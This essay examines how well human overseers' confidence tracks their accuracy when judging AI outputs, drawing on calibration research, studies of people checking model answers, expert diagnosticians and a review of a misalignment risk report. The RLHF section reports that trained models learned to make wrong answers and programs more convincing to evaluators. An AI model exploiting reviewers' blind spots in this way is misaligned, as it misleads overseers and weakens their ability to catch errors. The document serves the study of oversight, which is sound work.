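Merkle proves that a slope below 1 is easy to get. The slope is the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy, multiplied by the spread of mean confidence divided by the spread of accuracy. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the slope is below 1 whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. It usually will, because each answer counts as 0 or 1 towards accuracy, whereas confidence in a two-choice answer stays between 0.5 and 1.

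He then applied this to people who correctly sense their chance of being right on each question but report it with random error. They show the hard-easy effect if the variance of their error is smaller than the average of t(1 − t), where t is the chance of being right on a question. If those chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average is 0.167. Estimates of the error variance are much lower, from about 0.015 to 0.03. He also simulated 353,495 sets of data, and the effect was missing from only 146, all of which had settings that made the simulated person almost certain about nearly every question.

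Merkle concludes that the hard-easy effect alone cannot show how people form confidence. Random error, fixed cut-offs, misleading questions and incomplete knowledge would all produce it, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

His argument has less force against a large effect in a large study. He assumed that every test draws its questions from the same range of difficulty, so his tests differ only by chance. When an experimenter makes some sets truly harder, luck matters less as the sets grow. Suppose the true accuracies of the sets average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a judge's confidence always equals the true chance of being right. The judge's expected slope then depends on the number of questions in each set:

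| Questions per set | Expected slope of a perfect judge |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

A slope of 0.36 would therefore be strong evidence that an overseer is miscalibrated if it came from batches of 1,000 outputs, but no evidence if it came from batches of ten. Another way to deal with unstable figures is to estimate the probability of being right with a statistical model instead of using raw shares of right answers, as Budescu and Johnson (2011) suggest in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*.

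### What the explanations predict for overseers

None of these studies tested people who judge AI outputs, so applying their findings to oversight is an inference. For each explanation, the table shows whether the hard-easy effect should disappear under three conditions if that explanation were the only cause.

| Cause | Overseers see a fair sample of outputs | They know how hard the outputs are | They get feedback |
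| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random error | No | No | Only if it makes their ratings less noisy |
| Fixed cut-offs | No | Only if they move their cut-offs | Only if it shows their accuracy on hard and easy outputs separately |
| Misleading items | Yes | Only if they also know which outputs mislead | Yes, if later outputs mislead in the same way |
| Incomplete knowledge | No, but errors cancel out across batches | Yes | Only if later batches are about as hard |

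A fair sample for an overseer would be a random draw from everything a model produces on some type of task, which many review processes would not provide. If an automatic check removes the obvious errors first, the errors that reach a reviewer are the ones that look right. Like the quiz writer who keeps the surprising city pairs, the filter makes the signs that reviewers rely on less reliable but gives reviewers no reason to lower their confidence. The laboratory results suggest that some overconfidence would remain on hard material even with fair sampling.

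Telling overseers how hard the outputs are would probably help, but it may not be enough. The people who guessed weights overestimated their scores in the hard condition even though they knew how close their guesses had to be, since Prims and Moore excluded anyone who could not repeat the rule. An organisation could also ask overseers how many of their verdicts in a batch they think were right, because people in the experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues judged such totals more accurately than single answers.

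The evidence on feedback is mixed. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about people whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Such people always expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of every earlier case before judging the next. Without that feedback, they expect it only under certain conditions. In either case, they may turn out to be miscalibrated. Moore and Healy showed their students the correct answers and their scores after each of the 18 quizzes, and found no steady improvement. On hard quizzes, average overestimation fell from 1.15 points in the first block of three quizzes to 0.69 in the second, but it was still 0.63 in the last. Their theory predicts little learning here, because a score on one quiz is little help in predicting how hard the next will be.

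Prims and Moore cite studies in which extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduced overconfidence, but they note that such feedback is rare in ordinary life. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies, although they seldom find out whether they were right. Overseers of AI systems would have a similar problem with the hardest outputs, where it may be impossible to tell which verdicts were correct. Feedback mainly on easy outputs, where people tend to be underconfident, could even make them more confident in general.

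### Why statistical errors can still do harm

Dorst argues that calibration is a good guide to how wrong people's judgments were, but a flawed one to whether they were rational. Someone who relies on an overseer's confidence needs to know how often the overseer's verdicts are wrong, whether or not the overseer was reasonable.

In the example of random error above, the person's underlying sense of their chances was perfect, yet a manager who skipped the second check on every answer given with 100% confidence would let through one wrong answer in ten while expecting none. Misleading questions can do more harm. On the selected sets with 65% accuracy, people's mean confidence was 75%, so someone who relied on that figure would expect 25 wrong answers in 100 and get 35. Those ten extra errors do just as much harm even if the people who made them judged the reliability of their cues correctly.

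Luck in measuring accuracy is different because it does not carry over to new cases. If a type of output looked hard only because an overseer had an unlucky week, the apparent overconfidence should disappear the following week. An organisation can check this with two batches of outputs with known answers, using the first to find the types its overseers get wrong most often and the second to measure overconfidence on those types. If the overconfidence persists in the second batch, anyone who uses the confidence ratings has to correct for it, whatever its cause.

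## Judging an AI's answer instead of giving one's own

An overseer's work can become harder because the model makes more mistakes or because the overseer gets worse at noticing them. These two changes affect overconfidence differently, and a more accurate model can hide how poorly the overseer notices mistakes.

### How often an accepted output is correct

Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, h the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and f the share of incorrect outputs that the overseer accepts (the rate of false acceptance). A share ph of all outputs is then both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is incorrect but accepted anyway. The chance that an accepted output is correct is

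ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

Here are three invented cases:

- On an easy task, p = 0.95, h = 0.95 and f = 0.2, which gives 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.
- On a hard task with a weak model, p = 0.5, h = 0.9 and f = 0.7, which gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) ≈ 0.56.
- On a task that is hard to check, with a strong model, p = 0.97, h = 0.9 and f = 0.7, which gives 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.021) ≈ 0.98.

Suppose the overseer's mean confidence in their verdicts is 90% in every case.

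| | Easy task | Hard task, weak model | Hard to check, strong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted outputs that are correct | 99% | 56% | 98% |
| Accuracy of all verdicts | 94% | 60% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | −4 | +30 | +2 |
| Share of errors accepted | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 350 | 21 |

The overseer shows the strong form of the hard-easy effect between the easy task and the weak model's hard task. With the strong model, the overseer's overconfidence almost disappears, but the overseer is no better at checking and still accepts 70% of the errors. An organisation that compared only average confidence with average accuracy would miss this problem.

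Looking at the rejections separately would reveal the overseer's overconfidence. Out of 1,000 outputs from the strong model, the overseer rejects 106, but 97 of those outputs are correct, so only 9 rejections are right. If the overseer is 90% confident in the rejections too, they are overconfident about them by more than 80 percentage points.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct are

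p / (1 − p) × h / f.

The first factor depends on the model and the second on the overseer. On the easy task, h/f is 4.75, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by almost five. In the other two cases, h/f is only about 1.3. The strong model's outputs were 97% correct before the check. Among those the overseer accepted, just under 98% were correct, but the overseer also rejected 97 correct outputs.

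Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a similar problem in everyday use of AI. AI tools may be making things up less often, but users still miss false citations that look plausible and errors in summaries that are mostly correct.

### Checking answers at different levels of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, came close to testing the conjecture. They gave 32 language models five types of task, each with its own measure of difficulty, and asked people to check some of the answers.

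| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Find the word in 3 to 20 jumbled letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another city | How obscure the starting city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings of difficulty |
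| Transforms | Rework information, for example by shifting a conference schedule | Word counts and how much the text must change |

Zhou and colleagues first studied how hard people expected the questions to be, so that they could put the tasks on one scale. They chose the measures that best matched those expectations and converted each to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, a seven-letter anagram scores 50, and a question about the largest city near Toronto scores 92. The scale therefore measures how hard a question seems to answer, which may differ from how hard the answer is to check.

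In the second study, participants recruited online, mostly non-experts, labeled each model output correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often people took wrong answers for right ones at each level of difficulty, looking for a safe range of easy questions where models seldom erred and people caught the remaining errors. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. The questions about cities, science and reworking information had no such range, so people accepting wrong answers was a problem on easy questions too.

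Models made more errors as questions got harder, but people did not reject more answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can recognise hard questions but do not take difficulty into account enough when they check the answers. We would expect this if people kept the same cut-offs for accepting answers as questions got harder.

The flat rate of rejection also suggests that people were worse at checking the harder answers. If a share p of outputs are correct, and an overseer accepts a share h of the correct outputs and a share f of the wrong ones, the overseer accepts f + p(h − f) of all outputs. When h and f are fixed and h is greater than f, this total falls as the model gets worse. For example, an overseer with h = 0.9 and f = 0.5 accepts 86% of outputs when 90% are correct, but only 62% when 30% are correct. To still accept 86% in the second case, the overseer would have to accept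 at least 80% of the wrong outputs. This inference assumes that the answers people checked were wrong about as often as the models' answers in general.

The study does not show whether people were overconfident, because it recorded verdicts rather than probabilities. The "unsure" option is too coarse to replace a confidence rating. Confidence could also vary while the rejection rate stays flat, since a person can accept two answers and be much less sure of one.

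The error rates are out of date. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so p would be much higher for many of these questions today. According to the notes to the study's code, in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, several of the models' weaknesses persisted in OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, including errors on easy questions and a reluctance to decline hard ones. Those models are also old now, and the notes include no new results on human checkers.

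In the older data, early models often produced text that was not an answer at all, which is easy to spot. Models tuned with human feedback gave plausible wrong answers instead, and non-answers almost disappeared with GPT-4. If non-answers count as incorrect outputs, their decline raises f even when people check just as well as before.

### Later tests

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recorded confidence properly but did not vary difficulty. In their second study, 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

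After doing research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them somewhat to tell the two apart. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. If so, an overseer who works harder on a difficult output could become more confident without becoming more accurate. The study is more recent than Zhou and colleagues', but it used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that they had also tested.

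In a small pilot study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they believed ChatGPT's solutions to problems of varying difficulty. They surveyed students and staff at a German university in three waves of 21 to 36 people. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 81%, 67% and then 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed ChatGPT's solution was correct exceeded accuracy by 35 points, though fewer people thought they could prove it was correct.

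This looks like the hard-easy effect, but it is weak evidence. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated its solution, and they said whether they believed it instead of giving a probability. Accuracy was based on the answers that respondents submitted. The first three accuracy figures are consistent with a group of 21 people and the last with a group of 23, so the comparison may not involve the same people. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports on a third wave of a similar survey, in which people also trusted AI answers more than they felt able to verify them, but one measure of that gap was largest on simple problems.

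### What makes an output seem right

Overseers who cannot check an answer directly may rely on its style. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make language models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

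Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs generated without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons leave out refusals, which were much more common among the cautious outputs.

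Ratings of overall quality also correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run either way, since better answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, they showed crowdworkers model outputs written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual, even though they were told to judge whether the claims were true regardless of the request. A bad first impression apparently affected their judgments about facts, and a good one might do the same. The study collected error labels and quality ratings but not confidence, so it shows that assertive wording raises f but not whether people were surer of their verdicts.

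In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then give the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's ratings with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

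| Model | Accuracy on the selected questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, but the explanations did not convey this information to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people could give their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

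A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version only stated the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, so the extra text did not help people spot errors.

Wording that expressed uncertainty had a more useful effect. People gave lower ratings when a model wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to correct the model even when they rightly doubted it.

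Weak discrimination can produce a low slope without any further bias. Suppose an overseer gives correct outputs an average probability m₁ of being correct and incorrect outputs an average of m₀, whatever batch they come from. The mean for a batch is then

m₀ + p(m₁ − m₀),

so for each point that the model's accuracy falls, the mean rating falls by only m₁ − m₀ points. If ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure), a discrimination of 0.59 means that m₁ − m₀ is about 8 percentage points, or a slope of 0.08. An overseer with m₁ = 80% and m₀ = 72% would average about 80% on a batch that is 95% correct and 76% on one that is half wrong.

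This has two limits as a guide to real overseers. First, they may also notice that a question looks hard and lower all their ratings, which would raise the slope. Second, the slope here compares ratings of the model with the model's accuracy, not confidence in verdicts with the accuracy of those verdicts. The two comparisons agree only for an overseer who rates every output above 50% and so accepts everything. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across a range of model confidence but did not estimate how people's overconfidence changed with difficulty.

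### After training on human approval

If people reward answers that seem right, training on their approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and train the language model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared outputs from before and after such training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

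For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on people's judgments of similar answers and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgments for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitates how their evaluators checked code. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

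| Task and training signal | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, but the models were hardly any more accurate. Less effort from the evaluators does not explain the change, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

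Such a change could be hard to notice with a strong model. Suppose f rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as in the programming task, while h stays at 80%. If half of the model's programs are correct, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 73% to 63%. If 97% are correct, it falls only from 98.9% to 98.2%, even though the overseer accepts about 60% more incorrect programs.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate their confidence in steps of 25 points, but paid them in a way that discouraged ratings of 50%. They warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities, so only the verdicts are reliable evidence.

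| Study | What people reported | Was difficulty varied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Verdicts only | Yes |
| Hosking and colleagues | Error labels and quality ratings | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Probability that the model was right | Yes, but no slope estimated |
| Wen and colleagues | Verdicts, plus confidence that cannot be read as probability | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | Probability of each answer | No |
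| Hümmer and colleagues | Whether they believed the AI's solution | Yes, with four problems |

### When checking is easier than answering

A task can be hard to do but easy to judge. One 16-letter anagram scores 97 out of 100 on the difficulty scale used by Zhou and colleagues, but anyone shown the answer, "acknowledgements", can check it by crossing off the letters. This is probably why people caught errors over a wider range of difficulty on anagrams than on any other task.

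When checking is this easy, even a weak model is not much of a problem. Suppose only half of its outputs are correct, but the overseer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. Then 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.01), or about 98%, of accepted outputs are correct. The figure was the same for the strong model whose outputs were hard to check, but here the overseer catches nearly every error. Verdicts stay about 96% accurate however often the model fails, so the overseer has no reason to be less confident in them on tasks that are harder for the model.

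How well this argument applies depends on the claim being checked. A person can confirm that a word solves an anagram using only the word and the letters, but to confirm that a city is the largest within 98 kilometres of another, they have to rule out every other city in the area. An answer can also be simple to check in principle but tedious in practice. Checking a very long sum, for example, takes about as much work as doing it. Zhou and colleagues describe verification as generally straightforward for both anagrams and additions, yet people caught errors reliably only in the easy additions.

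A single failed test can show that a computer program is wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, incorrect programs that the model wrote before training typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, its incorrect programs could pass all three to five of the tests an evaluator wrote. Passing a test had become weaker evidence that a program was correct, even though tests were as easy to run as before.

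Checking seems to have been no easier than answering for the specialist questions that Recchia and colleagues used. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and got 73% right. Those who had GPT-4's answer to check got 73% or 74%, depending on the group, and would have got 75% by accepting every answer. With only ten people in the comparison group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for checking.

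More time can make checking easier. For the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so the questions were not beyond human judgment. Evaluators with three minutes still misjudged more than 40% of the outputs, even before the model's training. An overseer's accuracy on such material therefore depends partly on how much time they have, which their employer can change.

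## Expert judges on cases that are hard for experts

An organisation that doubts its reviewers can hire experts in the field. The experts should get more verdicts right, but they are also likely to receive the cases that other reviewers find too hard. Their confidence is a useful guide to those cases only if it falls when a case is too hard for them as well.

### Doctors on easy and difficult cases

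The closest human evidence comes from medicine. Meyer and colleagues (2013, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The table shows these ratings as percentages, so 7.2 appears as 72%.

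| Cases | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | 55.3% | 72% | +17 |
| More difficult | 5.8% | 64% | +58 |

Confidence fell by 8 points while accuracy fell by 49.5, so the slope of confidence on accuracy, b, is about 0.16. That is less than half the average of 0.37 among Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants.

This slope is more surprising because a diagnosis is an open question, and the students who answered open Trivial Pursuit questions had a slope of about 0.66. One possible reason for the difference is that a student knows when they can't name the flavour of a liqueur, but a doctor can nearly always think of a disease that fits some of the symptoms. An overseer reading a fluent AI answer is like the doctor, because they always have a plausible answer in front of them.

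Doctors who were more confident also asked for fewer additional tests. On the difficult cases, the doctors asked for more reference materials, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But *Bold and Wrong*, an article about the study, reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations.

With only four cases, a single misleading one could account for much of the result. An accuracy of 6% suggests that the difficult cases led most doctors to a wrong diagnosis, much as a quiz writer might pick city pairs for which the usual cue fails. The doctors may not have meant 6.4 out of 10 as a 64% chance of being right. If so, the overconfidence figures would change, but the doctors' ratings still hardly differed between cases they often got right and cases they almost always got wrong.

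Physiotherapists showed a similar pattern in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*. In that study, 127 physiotherapists chose a diagnosis for three virtual patients, then rated their confidence and the difficulty of each case.

| Case | Rated difficulty | Most common diagnosis | Share who chose it | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
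| Easy | 34.7 | Nonspecific low back pain | 94.5% | 75.7 |
| Medium | 48.8 | Ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease | 44.1% | 61.9 |
| Difficult | 55.0 | Cancer that has spread to the spine | 41.7% | 62.6 |

If only one diagnosis counts as right for each patient, accuracy cannot be higher than the share of physiotherapists who chose the most common diagnosis. If their confidence ratings are read as percentages, they were therefore overconfident by at least 18 points on the medium case and at least 21 on the difficult one. If the most common diagnosis was right in all three cases, they were underconfident by 19 points on the easy case, and b is about 0.26. They recognised that the difficult case was harder than the medium one, but they were no less confident about it.

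Doctors in training may also fail to seek more help when they find a case harder. According to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents found the cases they got wrong more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. Yet they wanted to consult a further resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the others. This last result doesn't measure the slope, because it compares people rather than cases, but it means a hospital could not identify its best diagnosticians by asking how sure they were.

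*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of melanoma on the face, is more encouraging. Participants were more often right when they were more confident, whatever their experience. Their accuracy depended more on how easy they found a lesion than on how experienced they were. On lesions they called easy, participants at two different skill levels got 79% and 82.6% right. These clinicians could evidently tell their better diagnoses from their worse ones, which is called discrimination. Good discrimination is compatible with a low slope, because someone can rank cases correctly and still lower their confidence too little on the hard ones.

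### Experts who are well calibrated

Weather forecasters and top bridge players are well known for good calibration. In bridge, a contract is one pair's commitment to win a certain number of tricks. Keren (1987) asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed, and found that the experts' probabilities matched the results well.

Weather forecasters and bridge players judge the same kind of event again and again, and they soon find out whether it happened. A hand of bridge is over in minutes, and a forecast of rain for tomorrow can be checked tomorrow. The results also leave little room for argument. By contrast, a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it.

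However, prompt and clear results are not enough to make people well calibrated. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's study at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw, where 190 players made 2,318 forecasts. Amateurs see the result of every hand just as experts do, but these players were poorly calibrated. About 40% of the contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded, while only about 75% of those they considered certain or almost certain did. In two of the tournaments, the researchers paid three randomly chosen players according to their Brier scores, but this made no difference to accuracy.

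Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players rarely make their forecasts explicit. That may be part of the explanation, since a player who never thinks "70%" has no definite forecast to compare with the result, whereas a weather forecaster leaves a record of probabilities. Experts have also played more hands and understand them better.

The Warsaw data also show an apparent hard-easy effect, which is probably an artefact. Krawczyk and Wilamowski measured how easy a contract was by its overtricks, the tricks won beyond the number promised. Players' forecasts were too optimistic when there were few overtricks and less so when there were many. But a hand can only have overtricks if the contract succeeded, so this measure depends on the outcome the players were trying to predict.

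Good average calibration among experts does not rule out a hard-easy effect either, as Clarke's experiment with words heard through noise showed.

Some people who oversee AI systems get prompt feedback on their judgments, as bridge players do. An engineer who reviews small code changes, writes down a probability that each will work and sees the test results the same day could build a useful record. A scientist who judges whether a model's research proposal is promising may wait years to find out. The engineer still faces a problem that weather forecasters do not, which is that developers keep replacing the models. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, so the engineer's experience of which code to trust can go out of date.

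### Feedback and calibration training

If feedback explains why some experts are well calibrated, giving people feedback should improve their calibration. Pulford and Colman tested this in their Trivial Pursuit experiment by telling half of the students the correct answer after each question. Students were underconfident by an average of 5.6 points with feedback and 3.3 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Feedback worked no better on hard questions than on easy ones. The students may not have needed feedback, since people usually have a fair idea of whether they know a trivia answer. Reviewers of specialist material often lack that sense of what they know, so the null result may not apply to them.

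Pulford and Colman also review earlier trials by Adams and Adams, Fischhoff and Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, Arkes and colleagues, and Sharp and colleagues, which had mixed results.

| Trial | What participants received | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adams and Adams (1961) | Information about their calibration | Better calibration, including on some related tasks |
| Fischhoff and Slovic (1980) | A warning that judging the origin of children's drawings might be impossible | Overconfidence fell by only about 5% |
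| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) | Training, with detailed statistics after every 200 questions | Better calibration, including on some other tasks but not all |
| Arkes and colleagues (1987) | Correct answers to practice questions that seemed easier than they were | Confidence fell so far that participants became underconfident |
| Sharp and colleagues (1988) | A statistical breakdown of their results, over four weeks | No significant improvement in calibration |

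Most of the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trial came after the first round of feedback, so the training need not take long. But they trained only 12 people, all of them acquaintances, and those who were well calibrated at the start did not improve. Sharp and colleagues found a different benefit: feedback improved people's "resolution", their ability to separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

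Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's previously trained participants were less confident overall than the untrained ones, but their slope was no higher. Training of this kind would reduce overseers' overconfidence on hard outputs but make them underconfident on easy ones, and the gap between hard and easy outputs would stay about as large as before.

Experience without feedback can increase overconfidence. Paese and Sniezek (1991) had people predict how well professional baseball players would perform. The participants grew more confident with practice, but their predictions did not improve. An expert who has reviewed a thousand AI outputs without learning which verdicts were wrong could easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

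Other methods do not require anyone to know the right answer. Koriat and colleagues asked people to write down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. Their accuracy did not change, but they became well calibrated at every level of confidence except the very highest. Writing one supporting reason, or one reason on each side, had no effect. The researchers concluded that the reasons against the chosen answer improved calibration. Arkes and colleagues found that people were also less overconfident when they expected to discuss their answers with others. An organisation could try both methods with its expert reviewers at little cost, although the experiments used general-knowledge questions rather than outputs a model had written to be convincing.

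### When experts supply the right answers

To measure an overseer's accuracy, researchers need to know which outputs are correct. For the hardest material, they usually rely on other experts, who also make mistakes.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows both the value and the limits of expertise. Rein and colleagues (2023) had people who held or were studying for doctorates write the questions, then had other experts in the same field answer them. These other experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

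The 65% measures how often two experts agreed. After the experts conceded their clear mistakes, they still disagreed with the writer on about a quarter of the questions, and either side could be wrong about any of these.

Even tests that need no specialist knowledge contain wrong reference answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen popular tests of language models, including tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension. In most of them, flawed questions or wrong reference answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. In one arithmetic problem, the reader was told that there were 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the reference answer was 2. Up to 30% of the examples in the reading tests had problems, often because a question had more valid answers than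 the test accepted.

Anyone can see the mistake about the cookies. A mistake in a graduate-level chemistry answer is harder to find, so it would be unsurprising if wrong reference answers were more common in harder sets. That would make even a perfectly calibrated overseer appear to show the hard-easy effect. Suppose an overseer gives correct-or-incorrect verdicts with a true accuracy of a, and a share e of the reference labels are wrong, independently of the overseer's own errors. The overseer's measured accuracy is then

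a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

because an overseer who is wrong about a mislabeled output gets credit for being right.

| Outputs | True accuracy and confidence | Wrong labels | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 2% | 93.2% | +1.8 |
| Hard | 80% | 15% | 71.0% | +9.0 |

In this invented example the true slope is 1, but the measured slope is 15/22.2, or about 0.68. Researchers who study expert overseers therefore need to check their labels most carefully on the hardest outputs. If the overseer and the labeler tend to make the same mistakes, the overseer instead looks more accurate than they are.

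### Why agreement is not accuracy

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers often ask several experts and report how often they agree. Consider two experts who judge whether an output is correct, each with a probability a of being right, and suppose that their errors on outputs of a given type are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

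a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement is 82% both for a = 0.9 and for a = 0.1. It is lowest when the experts are guessing and rises again on outputs that mislead them.

Suppose experts judge most of a model's outputs with 95% accuracy, but the rest contain a well-hidden flaw that each expert notices only 10% of the time. Two experts judging independently will agree on about 90% of the ordinary outputs and 82% of the flawed ones. When they agree about a flawed output, they are right only about 1% of the time, but a manager who saw only the agreement rates would conclude that the flawed outputs were just slightly harder to judge.

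Experts in the same field are likely to share such blind spots because they learned from the same textbooks and rely on the same signs of good work. They also read the same output, so if a model's training has made its errors more convincing, all the experts see those more convincing errors. Combining several uncertain verdicts therefore helps only to the extent that the experts make different errors.

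Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their search for wrong reference answers. They gave every question to several language models and inspected by hand only those where at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. If all the models agreed with a wrong reference answer, the error stayed in the test, so their error counts are minimums.

Disagreement is much more informative. The physiotherapists could choose among many diagnoses, and their choices varied widely on the harder cases. Based on the published percentages, two randomly chosen participants had about an 89% chance of giving the same diagnosis on the easy case, 28% on the medium one and 23% on the difficult one. Their average confidence fell by only about 13 points between the easy case and the difficult one. Comparing a few of their answers would have immediately revealed the difficulty, which someone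 looking only at the confidence ratings could have missed.

### Reviewers who doubt the available methods

Experts do sometimes report low confidence on a hard question. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report claiming that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

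The odds formula for accepted outputs helps explain why both opinions can be reasonable. Let p be the probability, before a review, that the risk is low. Let h be the chance that reviewers conclude "low" when the risk is low, and f the chance that they conclude "low" when it isn't. With invented values of p = 0.9, h = 0.95 and f = 0.8, a verdict of low risk raises the probability from 90% to only about 91%. Nearly all the reviewers' confidence then comes from what they knew beforehand, such as the limits of the models' abilities, and their confidence would have to fall as the models improved.

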